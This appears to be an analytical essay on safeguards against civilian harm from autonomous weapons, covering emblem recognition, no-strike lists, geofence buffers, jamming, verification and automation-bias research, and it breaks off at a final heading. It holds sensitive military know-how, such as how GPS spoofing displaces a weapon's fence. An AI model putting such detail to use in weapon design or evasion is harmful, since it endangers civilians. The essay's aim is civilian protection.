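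Small protective markings are hard for a drone's camera to recognise from far away. For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 0.6 metres at one kilometre, so a red cross 3 metres wide is only five pixels across. The free detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested did very badly on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The cross reaches that size at about 156 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in under six seconds. A computer could turn the drone away in that time, but a person would not have time to think about the decision.

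Darkness can hide a marking. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen workers in Gaza in April 2024, the Israeli army said the operators couldn't see the organisation's logo on the cars at night. A thermal camera may not show the marking either, because paint is usually about as warm as the roof under it.

If one side paints red crosses on its rocket launchers, the other side's engineers will be tempted to remove the rule that breaks off attacks when a drone detects the emblem. The law forbids such misuse, but one side's violation doesn't entitle the other to ignore every red cross. A drone can't investigate whether an emblem is genuine, so its designers have to choose between sparing some disguised launchers and hitting some real ambulances.

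A protective marking has no effect on a weapon that cannot detect it. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates will hit a building whether or not there is a red cross on the roof, and a munition that homes in on radar signals receives no image that could show the cross. In these cases, the marking can help only if an analyst or a program detects it in a recent image while people can still cancel the strike.

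### A digital emblem

The ICRC also wants an emblem that computers can read. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the subject. The group's charter, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, describes digital emblems as extending physical marks such as the red cross to digital communication channels.

Digital emblems are mainly meant to protect the computers of hospitals and aid groups from cyber attack. Fainchtein et al. list the ICRC's use cases, in which emblems would label web servers, personal devices, low-power devices, and networks. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) proposes a format for the emblem and a system for deciding whose emblems to trust.

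Such an emblem is essentially a short, digitally signed statement. It has to specify the address or device it covers, because otherwise anyone could copy it onto a military server. A soldier's software would check the signature and whether a trusted authority, such as a government, had vouched for the signer. Ideally, it could do this without revealing the check, since few attackers will use one that warns the target.

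No finished standard existed in mid-2026. A dispute over how many kinds of organisation should be allowed to use the emblem had delayed the working group's start, according to Ermert's *DIEM*. The approved schedule called for a final round of comments on the requirements by 30 November 2025, but they were still a working draft in July 2026, when Fainchtein et al. (2026) published a revision of *DIEM Use Cases and Requirements*. Even if the standard were finished, governments would still have to adopt it and armies would have to build readers for it.

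A digital emblem on a hospital's server wouldn't stop a drone that relies on a camera to recognise objects and has no network connection. A radio beacon on the roof might, if the drone had a receiver for it. Additional Protocol I already allows medical units to identify themselves by radio signals. But jammers could drown out the beacon, and anyone else with a receiver could use it to find the hospital. Just Security says that the ICRC is exploring an emblem for use against autonomous weapons, but that existing proposals are too technically demanding to be widely adopted.

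### Carrying the list on board

Under the American instruction, staff can display the no-strike list as an overlay on the maps in their command systems. A drone could also carry a copy. At 100 bytes per entry, a million entries would need 100 megabytes, far less than the storage of an ordinary phone. Before attacking, the software would estimate the target's position, compare it with every nearby entry and break off the attack if one was too close. This could save a listed clinic even if the classifier had labelled it a command post with 0.99 confidence, because the check doesn't depend on what the building looks like.

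A check against a no-strike list depends on the drone knowing where it is. If the drone's estimate of the target's position may be 60 metres off and the list entry's coordinates 25 metres off, the combined error is √(60² + 25²) = 65 metres. Designers would have to add that margin to the radius of the warhead's effects. Under heavy jamming, the error in the target's estimated position can grow to kilometres, and the check would then protect the wrong places. Boundaries enforced in flight have the same weakness.

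The copy also starts going out of date as soon as technicians load it. Suppose a region has 10,000 protected sites and 1% of them open, close or move each month. After six months in a warehouse, the drone's list would be wrong about nearly 600 of them. In a war the share would probably be higher, because schools and clinics relocate as the front moves. Technicians can load a new list just before launch, but a drone without a radio link can't receive changes after that.

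Finally, the enemy may capture the drone. The Russian computer that Ukrainian specialists opened after the Zaporizhzhia strike wasn't encrypted, and a no-strike list on a computer like that would reveal the position of every clinic that had given the attacker its coordinates. Encryption would reduce this risk, as would loading only the entries along the planned route, though a drone that drifted off that route would then have no entries for the places below it.

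## Geofences, time limits and abort functions

A no-strike list stored on a drone works as a set of geofences, which are software boundaries, around small areas where the drone may not attack. Civilian drones already have geofences. The drone maker DJI, for example, uses them to keep its products out of restricted airspace, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). A weapon can also have a time limit, which ends its search, and an abort function, which stops an attack that has already begun.

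### Stay-in and stay-out fences

A stay-in fence confines attacks to one area, such as a stretch of front line. A stay-out fence excludes an area, such as a hospital and its grounds. The difference matters most for unrecorded sites. A weapon with only stay-out fences may attack any school missing from the list of excluded places. A stay-in fence protects every school outside it, listed or not, but none of the schools inside.

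An army can combine the two, as NASA did for civilian drones in a prototype called Safeguard. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the operator sets one stay-in region and any number of stay-out regions within it. Each is a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. In flight, Safeguard estimates the drone's position, compares it with every boundary and sends a warning when the drone gets close to one. If the drone keeps going, Safeguard can cut power to the drone's motors.

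A weapon needs a similar sequence, but it also has to estimate the position of its target. If the target is on the permitted side of the boundary, the software allows the attack. Otherwise it inhibits the attack, so the weapon keeps flying but cannot dive. If the weapon is already diving, the software has to abort the attack. Designers must choose what the weapon does then, such as climbing and resuming its search, steering into open ground or switching off its fuze.

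The Safeguard geofence has its own navigation sensors and runs separately from the autopilot. Dill and colleagues note that most commercial geofences share a computer and sensors with the autopilot, so a single fault can disable both. On a weapon, it would also make sense to separate the geofence from the target recognition software, so that a wrong label can't override the geofence.

### How wide the buffer must be

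A warhead that explodes just inside a boundary can kill people on the other side, so designers need a buffer. A simple formula is:

buffer = harmful radius + z × position error + speed × reaction delay

The harmful radius is the greatest distance at which the warhead can injure people. The position error is the standard deviation of the navigation error, a measure of its typical size, and designers choose a larger z to be more cautious. If errors follow a normal distribution, z = 2.33 leaves a 1% chance that the error towards the boundary is larger than the buffer allows for. The last term is the distance the weapon travels before it reacts.

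For an invented munition with a harmful radius of 50 metres, a position error of 20 metres, a speed of 30 metres a second and a delay of half a second, the result is:

buffer = 50 + 2.33 × 20 + 30 × 0.5 = 111.6, or about 112 metres

The Minab school was less than 100 yards (91 metres) from the naval base, so a 112-metre buffer around the school would have extended at least 20 metres into the base. The overlap might have been much larger, since Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the two as separated by a painted wall.

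A stay-in fence around such a base would be even more restrictive. If the base were a square with sides of 300 metres, a 112-metre buffer inside each edge would leave a square with sides of 76 metres, about 6% of the base, in which the munition could attack. The Tomahawks that hit Minab carry far bigger warheads than this munition and would need a wider buffer. An army trying to destroy the whole base would have to use smaller or more accurate weapons, or accept a risk to the school.

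The reaction delay depends heavily on whether a computer or a person reacts. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) allowed 20 seconds for a decision about a drone flying at 250 knots, which gave a buffer of 2,572 metres. With the same 20 seconds, the invented munition would need a buffer of about 697 metres instead of 112.

The formula also assumes that the weapon can stop as soon as it reacts. In the simulations from *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026), the drone slows and descends through a warning zone one kilometre deep and stops exactly at the boundary. A fixed-wing munition can't stop in the air, so it needs extra room to turn.

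Cutting the power doesn't stop a drone at once either. Without air resistance, a munition flying level at 30 metres a second, 100 metres above the ground, would fall for about 4.5 seconds and land 135 metres further on, which is more than the buffer in the example. Safeguard allows for this by basing its buffer on the greatest distance the drone could travel without power. NASA (2020) cut the power to two drones in flight to study how they fall, including the effects of wind and of propellers that are still spinning.

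### When the position or the boundary is wrong

Even ordinary navigation errors can cause a drone to cross a geofence. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a flight in which an unmanned aircraft briefly crossed its boundary several times, possibly because its position estimate was wrong. A buffer can allow for small errors like these, but jamming and false signals can cause errors of kilometres.

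When jamming blocks satellite signals, the drone can estimate its position from sensors that measure its acceleration and turns, but the errors accumulate. If its speed estimate is wrong by one metre a second, its estimated position drifts by 60 metres a minute. That would use up the example's allowance for position error in 47 seconds.

Spoofing, the sending of false signals, can be more dangerous because the receiver gives a precise position that is wrong. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a hovering helicopter drone. The drone's computer calculated that the drone was rising and made it descend. If spoofing makes a weapon place itself two kilometres west of its true position, its whole stay-in fence moves two kilometres east. The weapon can then attack a village outside the intended area while its software shows it inside the fence.

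Cryptographic authentication lets a receiver reject false signals but doesn't prevent jamming. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds that only military systems use it and that authenticated signals remain largely unavailable to civilian operators. Cheap weapons built from civilian parts may therefore lack this protection.

Map matching avoids both problems, but the buffer formula doesn't cover its largest errors. The errors may be small in 99% of cases, while in the other 1% the software matches the view to a similar housing estate two kilometres away. If errors were normally distributed, raising z from 2.33 to 3.09 would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, but it adds only 15 metres to the buffer, which is too little to cover a two-kilometre error. A better safeguard is to estimate the position a second, independent way and forbid an attack when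 the two estimates disagree.

People can also supply the wrong position. In December 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, measured a Taliban position with a handheld GPS receiver and then changed its battery. The receiver reportedly displayed its own position when it restarted, and he passed those coordinates to a bomber. The satellite-guided bomb flew accurately to the coordinates it was given and killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. A stay-out fence around the controller's position could have stopped this attack if the aircrew had that position from another source.

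A weapon that navigates accurately can still strike a protected site if its geofence is outdated. The Minab school had its own wall by 2017, but according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), a nearby clinic got one only between 2022 and 2023. A stay-in fence traced around the base from a 2012 image would have included both. One traced from a 2020 image could have excluded the school but would still have included the clinic, which was also hit in the strikes on 28 February.

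A drone can cause harm outside its fence without attacking anything there. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia hit an apartment building on its way to the filling station. A fence that restricted only where the drone could attack, and not where it could fly, would not have prevented this. Dill and colleagues list parts thrown beyond the boundary as a separate hazard. Debris is even harder to contain when defenders shoot a drone down, because they then largely determine where it falls.

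### What happens inside the fence

A geofence limits where a weapon attacks but doesn't make its target identification more accurate. If a lorry carrying drainpipes drives into the permitted area, the detector can mistake it for a rocket launcher as easily as it could anywhere else.

A fence can still reduce misidentifications indirectly if it encloses an area with few civilian objects. In a district with 50 targets and 9,950 other objects, the detector described earlier found 95% of the targets and wrongly flagged 1% of the other objects, so only 32% of its alarms were correct. If a commander can draw a fence that contains 40 of those targets but only 400 of the other objects, the same detector will raise 38 correct alarms and four false ones, so about 90% of its alarms will be correct.

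*Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, on the Substack craigssmith, discusses zones in which drones could hunt any person or vehicle that matches programmed rules. It points out that such zones are much easier to justify on a depopulated stretch of front line than in a city. But even at the front, the assumption that everyone is hostile can be wrong, because ambulances come to collect the wounded and some residents refuse to leave or return for their belongings.

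An area cleared for firing can still contain the wrong target. During a 1996 naval exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 aircraft instead of the target it was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft had left the area the gun could engage.

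### Airliners and moving exclusion zones

A fixed geofence can protect a parked airliner, but it may also rule out nearby military targets. For example, a 112-metre buffer around the airliner would include a military transport parked 50 metres away.

Airliners in flight are much harder to protect because they quickly pass through a fenced zone. At 230 metres a second, an airliner crosses a zone ten kilometres wide in about 43 seconds. Fences along its planned route don't protect it if it has to divert. Шподарева relays a report from The Atlantic about an Il-96 that had earlier taken President Putin to Turkmenistan. It was unable to land in Moscow on 9 October, when the airports were closed, and flew to St Petersburg instead.

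An altitude limit can work better than a boundary on the ground. A drone that can't climb above 1,000 metres is no danger to an airliner at cruising altitude. A software ceiling of 32,000 feet might have prevented the Buk in eastern Ukraine from firing at Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was flying at 33,000 feet. But an air-defence crew would be reluctant to accept a ceiling that also protected high-flying bombers, and a ceiling wouldn't protect airliners flying low near an airport.

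A fence can also move with the aircraft. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes fences that software creates during a flight, for example as spheres around other drones. *Geofencing Basics* reports a proposal for drones to broadcast their position and a buffer that grows when they fly faster or their position is less certain.

A missile launcher could use airliners' ADS-B broadcasts in much the same way. Its software would draw a zone around each airliner and block any launch that might send a missile into one of these zones. Each zone would have to cover everywhere the airliner could reach before the missile arrived. An airliner flying at 230 metres a second travels 4.6 kilometres during a 20-second missile flight.

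This protection depends on accurate signals that the launcher can receive. If the software deletes a zone when the signal disappears, as it did before the Grozny shootdown, the airliner loses its protection. If the software instead enlarges the zone to cover everywhere the airliner might have gone, the radius grows to 69 kilometres after five minutes, and a crew defending a city against drones would probably override it. Spoofing can be even worse, because a false position in the broadcast moves the zone away from the airliner.

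An enemy bomber could also broadcast a civil identity, or an army could simulate airliners above its own radars to keep munitions away. These false broadcasts stop attacks, so they don't endanger civilians directly. But crews who lose several real targets this way will have a reason to switch the zones off.

Some civilian drones already receive ADS-B and warn their pilots about nearby aircraft, but these warnings don't enforce an exclusion zone. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a weapon in service enforces one, because armed forces rarely publish the conditions under which their software withholds fire.

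### Time limits and self-deactivation

The information behind an attack becomes less reliable the longer a weapon searches. The Harpy can stay over an area for up to nine hours, according to CEPA. If its operator launches it at three in the morning over empty streets, it could still be searching at noon, when a school near a target radar is full. A two-hour limit would end the search at five in the morning.

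The law does not specify how many hours an assessment made before launch remains valid. Sari cites researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute who treat this as an open question. The answer depends on how quickly the surroundings can change, since an empty stretch of sea may look the same all day while a road can fill with refugees in minutes.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy (DoD, 2023) calls for measures to ensure that weapons complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The limit on area was new, as the original 2012 text limited only time (Scharre, 2023). The wording may have changed since 2023, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to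 Bloomberg's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) explains that the Red Cross and the UN expert group's draft also propose limits on where autonomous weapons operate.

A weapon with a time limit needs a mechanism that makes it harmless when the time runs out. The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 requires this of unanchored naval contact mines, which must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

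A later treaty, the 1996 version of the protocol on landmines, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may stay active. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, for instance when its battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

A drone usually runs out of fuel or battery power within hours, which ends its search with the explosive still on board. It can then blow itself up in the air, which scatters fragments, or land intact, which leaves a warhead that a child could find. Landing is safe only if the fuze reliably disarms itself, and even then the explosive remains. Designers should therefore also choose where the drone comes down, which again requires it to know its position.

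### Recall and lost links

An operator with a working radio link can cancel an attack that software would continue, for example if a bus stops beside the target. According to research for the ICRC (2023), most makers of loitering munitions say that an operator monitors the weapon over a two-way link and must authorise the use of force. If the link fails, the operator can no longer monitor the weapon or authorise force, so designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon does next.

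| Behaviour after losing the link | Main danger to civilians |
|---|---|
| Fly home | The route may cross populated areas or busy airspace |
| Circle until the link returns | The weapon may run out of fuel over a town |
| Continue to a target that a person chose | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |
| Search for a new target | The weapon may misidentify something, and nobody can correct it |

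Even a cautious choice can fail if the software malfunctions. According to Dill and colleagues, an American MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

Jamming is less dangerous to civilians if a drone attacks only while it receives a coded "continue" signal, because jamming the signal stops the attack. If the drone instead attacks unless it receives a coded "stop" signal, jamming prevents the operator from stopping it. But an enemy with enough jammers can make a drone that needs a "continue" signal useless, so an army buying drones to get past those jammers will prefer the second design, or a drone with no receiver at all.

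The safe rule for a geofenced drone is to forbid attacks when its position is uncertain, but this too allows the enemy to disarm the drone by jamming. Commanders who lose many drones this way will want engineers to relax the rule.

ARI considers jammed battlefields the strongest military case for autonomy, but also the place where unintended attacks are most dangerous, because nobody can recall the weapon. Newsbomb reports that the drones in the planned Ukrainian attack on Moscow's airports were given autonomy to help them get past Russian jamming of the link to their operators. If planners had learned an hour into a three-hour flight that an airliner was parked beside the target, they might have been unable to call off the drones.

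Some of this danger is avoidable because jamming is stronger in some places than in others. A long-range drone could carry a receiver and turn back unless it got a final confirmation before entering the jammed area. On a three-hour flight with jamming in the last hour, commanders could decide whether to confirm the strike using information up to two hours newer than they had at launch. They still couldn't recall the drone during the last hour, which is long enough for several airliners to arrive at the gates.

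## Verification before engagement

Verification is the check, before an attack, that the target is what the attacker believes it to be and that the attacker may lawfully hit it. A geofence can keep a weapon away from a school in the next district, but it doesn't establish whether a building inside the fence is a barracks. People or software can do this check, but it only helps if it can catch errors that earlier steps missed.

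### The legal duty

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The lawyer Natali Gbele notes in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the duty to verify is also customary law, so it applies to the United States even though it has not ratified the Protocol.

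"Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances at the time. This depends on the available information, time and equipment, so the law contains no fixed list of checks. A commander who attacks from a distance may rely on intelligence services but still has to judge how far to trust them.

Gbele cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who argues that if journalists could identify the school in Minab from open sources, the military probably could have too. The military had more to check, because the journalists knew which building to look up, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But at 15 minutes per target, 1,000 internet searches take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. Staff could also have done the searches before the war, since buildings don't move. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker excuse here than it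 would be for a missile crew with a minute to decide.

Gbele also cites a New York Times report that intelligence officers are expected to consult newer satellite data when the information about a target is out of date. If so, the check was already part of American procedure, which makes it hard to call infeasible.

A search of open sources that finds no school doesn't show that there is none, and an enemy could put up a website for a school that doesn't exist. Search results are therefore best used as a reason to doubt a target and look again, never as clearance to attack.

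The duty also depends on people knowing how unsure they are. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* warns that poor analysis can lead to misplaced confidence in an identification, so that nobody takes the steps that might have corrected it. Gbele similarly argues that commanders must check the reliability of the AI system as well as the target, because a human decision-maker is little protection if unvalidated software has filtered everything that person reads. This seems right as a general rule, but her suggestion that Maven itself may have classified the school as military goes further than the evidence, which points to an old database entry.

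### What a reviewer sees, and for how long

A person who approves a target may see a video with a coloured box around a lorry, or just a name, a function and a set of coordinates. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023) describes a hypothetical commander who reads a chatbot message stating that none of the buildings near a suspicious truck is civilian, but that this is unconfirmed. The truck is about to disappear between two compounds, and the screen shows a button for approving the attack, but the commander has no way to test the chatbot's conclusion.

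To verify a target's label, a reviewer needs a recent image, its date, and the source of the claim about what the building is for. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The time available to verify each target also matters, and it depends on staffing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite an earlier finding that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves over one eight-hour shift, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time, for verification and all other work on it. The number of people who reviewed the first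 day's targets in Iran is not public.

More review time doesn't help if the standard of proof is low. Early reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks people as targets, claimed that officers had only seconds to review each name. Kahn and her co-authors think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, officers could have approved the same names even with an hour to review each one.

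### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The CENTCOM staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence would be an example of omission. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

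*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features hidden. In most rounds they then got advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

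In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the differences are small and the 23% includes people who sensibly corrected a mistake. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5.

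In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the older survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
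| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while testing made almost no difference to the young public.

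The last row is hard to interpret, although Kahn and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of algorithm aversion. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of rounds they analysed, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, is about the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed with them.

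The cadets' better results may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't show this. The two surveys were three years apart, the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, which may matter more for target lists.

Professionals may do better than survey participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace who had no stake in the task. Where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But reliable software can make its users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made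 more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved a long run of correct targets is therefore poorly prepared to notice that the next one is a school.

Real cases are difficult to classify as either automation bias or algorithm aversion. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof, a law professor, calls automation bias a primary cause of the Iran Air 655 shootdown, saying that the ship's Aegis system had labelled the airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues use the same case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected this. The Pentagon's 1988 investigation supports neither version, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and a sailor announced that the plane was an F-14.

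### The record of people without AI

Soldiers often misidentified people and buildings before AI. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

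Crootof instead says that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm *incidents* in Afghanistan, based on a study of more than 2,000 incidents. Counting incidents differs from counting casualties because a strike that kills 30 people is one incident. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* also describes its sample of over 2,000 incidents as covering 20 years of military operations, so some may come from other wars. In either version, misidentification was a leading cause of harm when people made every decision to fire.

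Neither version shows how often people were wrong. Suppose soldiers decided 100,000 times whether to shoot and misidentified the target 500 times. They would have been right 99.5% of the time, and misidentification could still account for half of the casualties. Comparing people with software requires error rates for both on similar targets.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes how his well-equipped unit made such an error in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners may have been watching the same movement, and the intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy there, so the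 three reports may have supported each other less than they seemed to.

According to CNA, moving decisions away from the moment of engagement helped in Afghanistan. From 2009, planners looked more carefully at risks to civilians before an operation and used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity in an area looked like. A patrol that already knows girls cut grass in a certain field each morning, for example, doesn't have to work that out under fire. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness.

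### Machine checks

Software can check a target in several ways, the simplest of which is to require a higher score before attacking. In the invented district of 10,000 objects, 50 of them targets, the detector raised 47.5 correct alarms and 99.5 false ones. If a higher threshold cuts the share of targets it finds from 95% to 60%, and the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, about 30 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain. But a higher threshold does not filter out wrong labels that have high scores.

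Abstention deals with some of those cases. The software makes no identification when an object is too unlike anything in its training data, and the weapon then holds fire or passes the image to a person. But real targets also look unfamiliar when they are dirty, damaged or half hidden. The strictest of the aircraft classifiers described earlier rejected about 70% of the types it was trained to recognize. At that rate, only 14 of the 47.5 correct alarms would remain. Abstention also doesn't help when a school closely resembles the barracks in the training data.

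A second check can do much better, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose it examines every alarm, also confirms 95% of real targets and also wrongly confirms 1% of everything else:

| Check | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| Higher threshold | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Second check with independent errors | 45 | 1 | 98% |
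| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 45 | 50 | 47% |

The last two rows describe checks with the same advertised accuracy. The number of false alarms that remain is:

false alarms left = F × [r + (1 − r) × f]

If the first detector raises 99.5 false alarms, and the second check repeats half of them and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest, then 99.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 50, false alarms remain. For nine in ten of the remaining alarms to be right, the second check could repeat only about 4% of the first one's errors. The most important figure is therefore how often the two checks fail together, and a manufacturer who quotes their accuracy without measuring this leaves it out.

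The same formula applies to a human reviewer. If reviewers look at the raw image and judge it for themselves, r may be small. If they mostly trust the box on the screen, r approaches 1 and the review adds little.

A second sensor helps to the extent that it measures something different from the first. If an ordinary camera mistakes a lorry carrying drainpipes for a missile launcher, a thermal camera beside it will show the same long tubes. A receiver that detects a launcher's radio signals provides more independent evidence, but a launcher may not be transmitting. Sensors mounted on the same platform can also share an error, as they would have on the misaligned Iranian launcher in Tehran.

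For buildings, a newer image may be more useful than another sensor. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) suggest software that would compare the image used to estimate civilian harm with one taken just before the attack, and alert staff to differences such as extra vehicles beside a house. They also propose software that warns analysts when they are no longer tracking the original vehicle, which can happen when two cars pass under a bridge.

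The result of the comparison depends on the age of the older image. The walls around the Minab school were finished by 2017, so comparing pictures from 2020 and 2026 might have shown no important change. The software would have needed a picture from when an analyst last had good reason to call the building military. If the label was wrong from the start, there may be no change to find.

Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they didn't see armed forces seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. They point out that precision-guided weapons don't protect civilians who have been mistaken for a target. There were exceptions, including Australian forces, which had already run field experiments with software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross.

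### Must a person confirm each target?

Ramos thinks a person should make the decision to engage, at least in close combat on the ground, despite his own mistake. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier judges which from behaviour and context that a classifier doesn't understand. Ramos accepts that software could have helped him in 2009 by pointing out contradictions. Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Red Cross and many civil society groups go further and want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

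A person can also notice something that no designer thought of, and human reviewers don't share every blind spot, as copies of one model do. However, Ramos is too optimistic about autonomy in the air. He lists high altitude and structured airspace among the places where it may work because there is little clutter, but the airliners shot down since 1988 were flying in that kind of airspace.

CNA replies that requiring a human decision to fire is a weak safeguard, since people made that decision in all the Afghan cases. This is a good argument against relying on human confirmation alone, but a weaker one for dropping it, because a count of civilian casualties leaves out every attack that a soldier called off after a second look.

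Others hold that it is enough for people to approve the target profile and the area. In 2023 members of the UN's conventional weapons treaty reached a non-binding agreement that armed forces using autonomous weapons probably need to "limit the duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation", MIT Technology Review reported. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compare this to how many Western armies already work, with a commander setting the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates deciding the details. Approving each action would be micromanagement and would defeat the purpose of a machine that can act when the radio link fails. Automated air defences already work within limits that people set in advance, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out.

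The comparison with subordinates is weak. A lieutenant with orders to destroy a barracks will usually stop if children come out of it, because he understands what the order was for. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles behind this style of command. A commander who approves the detector's profile for the whole invented district also accepts about two wrong attacks for every right one. In the small fenced area described earlier, about nine in ten attacks would be right. Approval in advance is defensible where there are few civilian objects to confuse with targets, and somebody has to establish that before launch.

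The third position is that machines may come to verify targets better than people. A drone doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can wait for a clearer view when a soldier would have to shoot first or risk his life. CNA argues that states should compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. If autonomous weapons do so less often, using them might count as a "feasible precaution" under Article 57. The logic is sound, but nobody has published the comparison it depends on. That comparison would have to cover the same kinds of targets in the same surroundings. It would also have to count rare failures that affect every copy of a model at once, which an average from a few hundred attacks could easily miss.

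Much of this disagreement disappears if software may stop an attack but never start one. When a machine check that can only veto is wrong, the attacker may miss some targets, but the check can't add a civilian to the list. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, takes the compatible view in Air & Space Forces Magazine that people should remain accountable, while AI might help armed forces harm fewer civilians. There are usually hours or years to check a building, so an army could require both that a person approve the attack and that the software not veto it. A drone without a radio link can carry the veto software but can't receive a person's approval.

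Operators could still miss a problem that the software fails to flag, so a screen that shows no warning should also list which checks the software ran and how old the images were.

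## What testing can show and what the rules require

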